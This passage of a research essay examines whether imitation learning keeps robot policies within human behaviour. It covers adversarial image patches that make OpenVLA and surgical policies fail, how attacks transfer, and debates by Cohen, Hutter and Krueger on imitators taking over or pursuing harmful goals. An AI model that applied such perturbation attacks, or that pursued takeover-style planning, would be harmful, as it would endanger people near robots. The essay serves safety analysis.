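A fixed limit has to allow every action that the task requires in any scene. If *H*(*o*) is the demonstrator range in scene *o*, the permitted set *A* must satisfy

$$A\supseteq\bigcup_{o}H(o)$$

An attacker only needs an action that is in *A* but not in *H*(*o*) for the current scene. OpenVLA's action bins already limit actions tightly in this way, but the farthest-action patch still made every run fail.

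No reasonable check on speed or range would catch a robot that closes its gripper too early, stands still or pushes a needle in a slightly wrong direction. A force limit might prevent some of the damage from a misdirected needle, but it would have to allow enough force to push a needle through tissue.

Speed limits reduce the harm an attack can cause before someone stops it. An arm with a top speed *v* moves at most *vt* in the *t* seconds before an alarm. Keeping that distance to one centimeter with a two-second delay would require a limit of 5 millimeters a second. Moving an object 30 centimeters would then take a minute, whereas whole demonstrations of the two-armed tasks in Zhao and colleagues' work took 8 to 14 seconds.

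A limit on actions can be tighter if it depends on the scene, as emergency braking does, but then it needs a trustworthy measurement of whatever makes the action harmful. A distance sensor is enough to prevent a collision with the car ahead. But to stop an arm from picking up a knife instead of a carrot, the safety system would have to recognize the objects itself, probably with another camera and another network, which an attacker could also try to fool.

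## Does learning from humans keep a robot within human behavior?

Learning from people doesn't guarantee that a robot will behave like a person. A cloned policy usually acts much as its demonstrators did when the camera images resemble the recordings, but an attacker can make it act differently by changing the images in a way that a person would hardly notice. These attacks are weaker evidence against the broader claim that imitation is a safe way to build AI, because its defenders mostly argue about catastrophes that would take far more skill than any attacked robot has shown.

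### The argument in three steps

The case for expecting human behavior from a cloned policy goes like this:

1. In ordinary scenes, competent demonstrators don't take certain actions, such as closing the gripper before the arm reaches the cup.
2. Training makes the policy's actions match the demonstrators' on the recorded observations.
3. The match carries over to the observations that the policy receives in use.

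If all three are true, the policy won't take those actions either.

The attacks refute the claim that a cloned policy's match with human behavior carries over to every image it might receive. Kalra and colleagues' fixed patterns, for example, ruined the performance of policies that nearly always succeeded with clean images. The attacks don't change what demonstrators do or undo the training, since the attacker leaves the policy's weights alone.

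The mistake is to treat an average as a worst case. Let dist be the distance from the policy's action to the nearest action in *H*(*o*), the demonstrator range for scene *o*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}\big[\mathrm{dist}(\pi_\theta(o),H(o))\big]\le\eta\quad\not\Rightarrow\quad\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{dist}(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),H(o))\ \text{is small}$$

where *P* is the distribution of unaltered images and η is a small number. Optimized perturbations almost never occur under *P*, so a policy could be badly wrong on all of them without raising the average. Testing it on more clean images from the same camera wouldn't reveal the problem.

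At least for policies with high success rates in normal operation, those rates support the weaker claim that the match with human behavior carries over to most unaltered images of similar scenes.

### Is imitation a safety property?

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen asked whether many fast computer imitations of people could stop anyone from building a more dangerous kind of AI. He imagined putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio, and recording what they typed. A learner would then pick the most probable policy from a set that included the true one, and the developers would freeze it. Cohen thought this policy would be safe to run if it was learned from enough recordings, although a real system would need approximations.

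Some commenters objected that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, so good imitations of them wouldn't be either. Another objection was that an imitation accurate enough to be safe might take more data and computing power than a dangerous system would. Cohen replied that moderate errors about human values wouldn't be disastrous, because it would take a very large error to model a person as having no concern for human life.

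In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger worried that a system trained to imitate a person might pursue harmful intermediate goals that the person never would. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner that favors simple explanations should learn to plan too, but probably not exactly as humans do. For instance, it might plan without a time limit even if the person plans only a limited time ahead. Krueger was very uncertain how much this matters. He noted that errors in imitation may be harmless and that developers could choose models that can't easily learn to plan.

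In the comments on his post, Cohen argued that a learner that weighs hypotheses by the evidence would quickly reject the hypothesis that it was watching a superhuman planner, since nobody in the recordings takes over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument but said he was picturing a neural network, which might suddenly learn to plan, learn the human limits on planning only later, and be dangerous in between.

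Cohen and Hutter (2025) develop Cohen's side in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be imitating humans extremely poorly, and training works against that. They reply to Krueger that a learner has to explain all of its data, so a model that acts like a person in most contexts but plans optimally in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated.

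Christiano's *Against mimicry* raises a difficulty closer to the robot experiments. If a system can't match a human exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates the match. The cloning loss rewards a good approximation on the recordings but does little to constrain how the policy responds to other images, and attackers exploit this.

Cohen and Hutter expect training to remove differences between the imitator and a human, but training can only remove differences that affect the loss. If a robot arm closes its gripper far too early only on doctored images, ordinary training never penalizes the error, even though it makes the arm easy to tell from a human demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter don't discuss deliberately altered inputs, and the robot results suggest that good imitation on ordinary inputs doesn't ensure humanlike behavior on altered ones. This doesn't refute their conclusion, which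 concerns extinction and much more advanced learners.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that a different kind of learner does stay close to its demonstrator's behavior. It keeps learning while it acts and hands the decision to the demonstrator when it is unsure.

The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as probable, including itself. For each action *a*, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these top models assigns:

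$$\pi^i(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_\alpha(h)}\pi'(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\pi^i(a\mid h)$$

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, Π_α(*h*) is the set of top models, and θ is the probability of asking the demonstrator. Suppose there are two top models. One predicts that the demonstrator goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4, and the other predicts 0.3 and 0.7. The learner goes left with probability 0.3, goes right with probability 0.4, and asks with the remaining 0.3.

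If the true model of the demonstrator is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's real probability, so the learner never chooses by itself an action the demonstrator would never take. The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is that model's prior weight.

This part of the proof holds for any environment, so it would cover an attacker who alters the camera images, as long as the demonstrator sees the same images. If the top models' predictions differed on an altered frame, the learner would become more likely to ask the demonstrator for help. An attacker might still stall the robot by making it ask constantly.

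Cohen and colleagues also prove that the learner asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. They prove, too, that if the environment doesn't react to who chose an action, events that are extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the learner. This last guarantee is weak. If an event's probability under the demonstrator falls from one in 10¹⁰ to one in 10²⁰, the bound for the learner shrinks by a factor of about eight at best.

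They also ran a small simulation in which the learner imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

The theorem doesn't explain this good result. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, but with equal prior weights and the experiment's α, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Even without the theorem, the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length.

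Ordinary cloned policies don't meet the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption or requirement | Cloned robot policy |
|---|---|
| One of the models is exactly the demonstrator | A finite network can only approximate a person |
| The learner keeps many weighted models | Training normally produces one set of weights |
| Someone sets α well below the true model's prior weight | Nobody knows that weight, and the policy has no α |
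| The set of actions is finite | OpenVLA has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible actions, and diffusion policies have continuous ones |
| The demonstrator is always on call | The policy never asks, and at 20 actions a second a person would have 0.05 seconds to answer |
| The environment doesn't react to who is acting (for the result about unlikely events) | An attacker could wait until the robot is in control |

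Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the biggest of these problems. They say that assuming an exact model of the demonstrator is infeasible in many contexts, and that they can't give general guidance on setting α. They think a good approximation would plausibly also keep bad events rare, but they don't prove it.

The attacks on robots are therefore consistent with the theorem, which doesn't protect those robots. A practical substitute is to train several networks and ask a person what to do when the networks disagree, as Menda and colleagues did in 2019. But an attacker might find a perturbation that pushes all the networks toward the same wrong action, so that they don't disagree. This is a realistic concern because perturbations often transfer between policies trained on the same task.

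### How much do the attacks matter?

Optimized perturbations don't arise by chance, which explains why random noise barely affected the surgical policies. Jin and colleagues suggest that pretraining and the sensor noise already in the recordings may have prepared the policies for random noise. A robot that nobody attacks will probably never meet an optimized perturbation, so one could argue that the match's failure on some images makes little practical difference.

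Robots can also fail without being attacked. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed simulated scenes without optimizing the changes against any policy. Moving the camera lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 1.1%, and changing the lighting lowered it to 4.4%. π0's rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. Other results were much milder; OpenVLA-OFT, for example, still succeeded in 85.8% of runs when the lighting changed.

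These are task failures, so they don't show that the robots did anything a person wouldn't. Fei and colleagues came closer to showing that in another test, where they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots still tended to carry out the original task. A demonstrator asked for tomato sauce wouldn't normally fetch the soup, so this is a scene mismatch that occurred without an attacker.

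Another reply is that attackers rarely have the weights. Without them, attacks are often much weaker. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) reports that the best earlier patches made with one OpenVLA model caused an average failure rate of only 37.5% on 11 other models, although the paper's own patches transferred better. Han and colleagues tested one of the earlier transfer methods on π0-FAST and found that it caused a 26.0% failure rate, compared with 20.8% for an unoptimized patch.

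The researchers' own black-box attack did far more damage, but it caused failures in only 49% of runs when tested with a sixteenth of its usual queries. A company that keeps its weights private and limits queries would probably be much safer, but this doesn't protect someone who deploys a public model unchanged.

An attacker also needs access to the camera signal, which is difficult but not impossible to get. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers intercepted a surgeon's commands to a remote robot through an unauthenticated protocol. Keeping the weights secret makes an attack less likely but does not change how the policy responds to a perturbed image, so any protection it gives does not come from the policy's training on human behavior.

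When an altered image really hides or falsifies the scene, it may be unfair to expect a robot to do better than a person, since people with corrupted vision also make mistakes. But small perturbations of the kind used against robot policies have little effect on what people see, and the surgical policies failed even though they received correct joint positions throughout.

Larger pretrained policies may imitate people more closely, and there is some evidence for this under ordinary changes to the scene. *ΔWAM* (2026) compares policies on the changes that Fei and colleagues introduced and reports average success rates of 85.7% for π0.5 and 53.6% for the older π0. However, a rerun of π0 scored 69.4%, so part of the gap may come from differences in training or testing. The paper's own policy had the highest average, 87.8%, without large-scale pretraining on robot data, so more robot data is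 evidently not the only way to improve.

Optimized perturbations are a harder test than ordinary changes, and size and pretraining weren't enough to protect π0 in the surgical trials or π0.5 in simulation. Later models may do better, but their performance on ordinary changes won't be enough to show that they resist optimized ones.

A movement that is normal in one scene can be badly wrong in another. This answers the last objection, that each movement is still one a human might make, which OpenVLA's bins almost guarantee for each separate axis.

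Normal movements can also add up to an abnormal path. If an attack shifts each action by half a millimeter in the same direction, a robot that takes 20 actions a second can be 10 centimeters off course after ten seconds. The diffusion policy in Jin and colleagues' experiments went wrong gradually like this. The objection that learning from humans keeps a robot within human behavior is even weaker for ACT and π0, which tended to overshoot abruptly.

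### Skill and conduct

The claim that an imitator stays within human behavior can mean that it can't achieve anything its demonstrators couldn't, which is a bound on skill. It can also refer to a bound on conduct, where in every scene the imitator does only what a demonstrator might do there, so that π(*o*) is always in *H*(*o*).

Neither bound implies the other. An untrained network that moves a robot arm at random has no skill, but it immediately breaks the bound on conduct. Now suppose a task takes ten decisions and demonstrators get each one right 80% of the time, independently. They complete the task in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰), while a policy that always makes their most common choice completes it every time. The policy is far more reliable than any demonstrator, even though a demonstrator might have made every one of its choices.

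The attacks are evidence that learning from humans does not keep a robot's conduct within human limits when someone alters the images it sees. They provide almost no evidence about whether its skill stays within those limits, because most attacked robots failed at their tasks, and others either did a task the policy had already learned or followed a route that a person chose at a keyboard.

None of these robots showed the kind of planning that Krueger worried about either. But the experiments weren't a good test of his argument, because they used short tasks and policies that choose only brief sequences of movements. The presence or absence of odd motion under attack doesn't show whether a policy has learned a harmful goal.

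Cohen and Hutter's case relies on limits to both human skill and human conduct. They argue that humans couldn't produce a plan that takes over the world, and that very few would accept extinction. A perturbation that makes an imitator act unlike a person doesn't give it the ability to carry out such a plan, so the argument about skill still holds. The argument about conduct would need separate support for inputs that an attacker has chosen.

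Limiting a robot to its demonstrators' level of skill does little to protect people nearby, because it takes no more skill than that to snap a needle or drive out of a lane. A hospital or carmaker that counts on human-like behavior needs a limit on what the robot does, and cloning alone doesn't provide one when someone can alter the images the robot receives.
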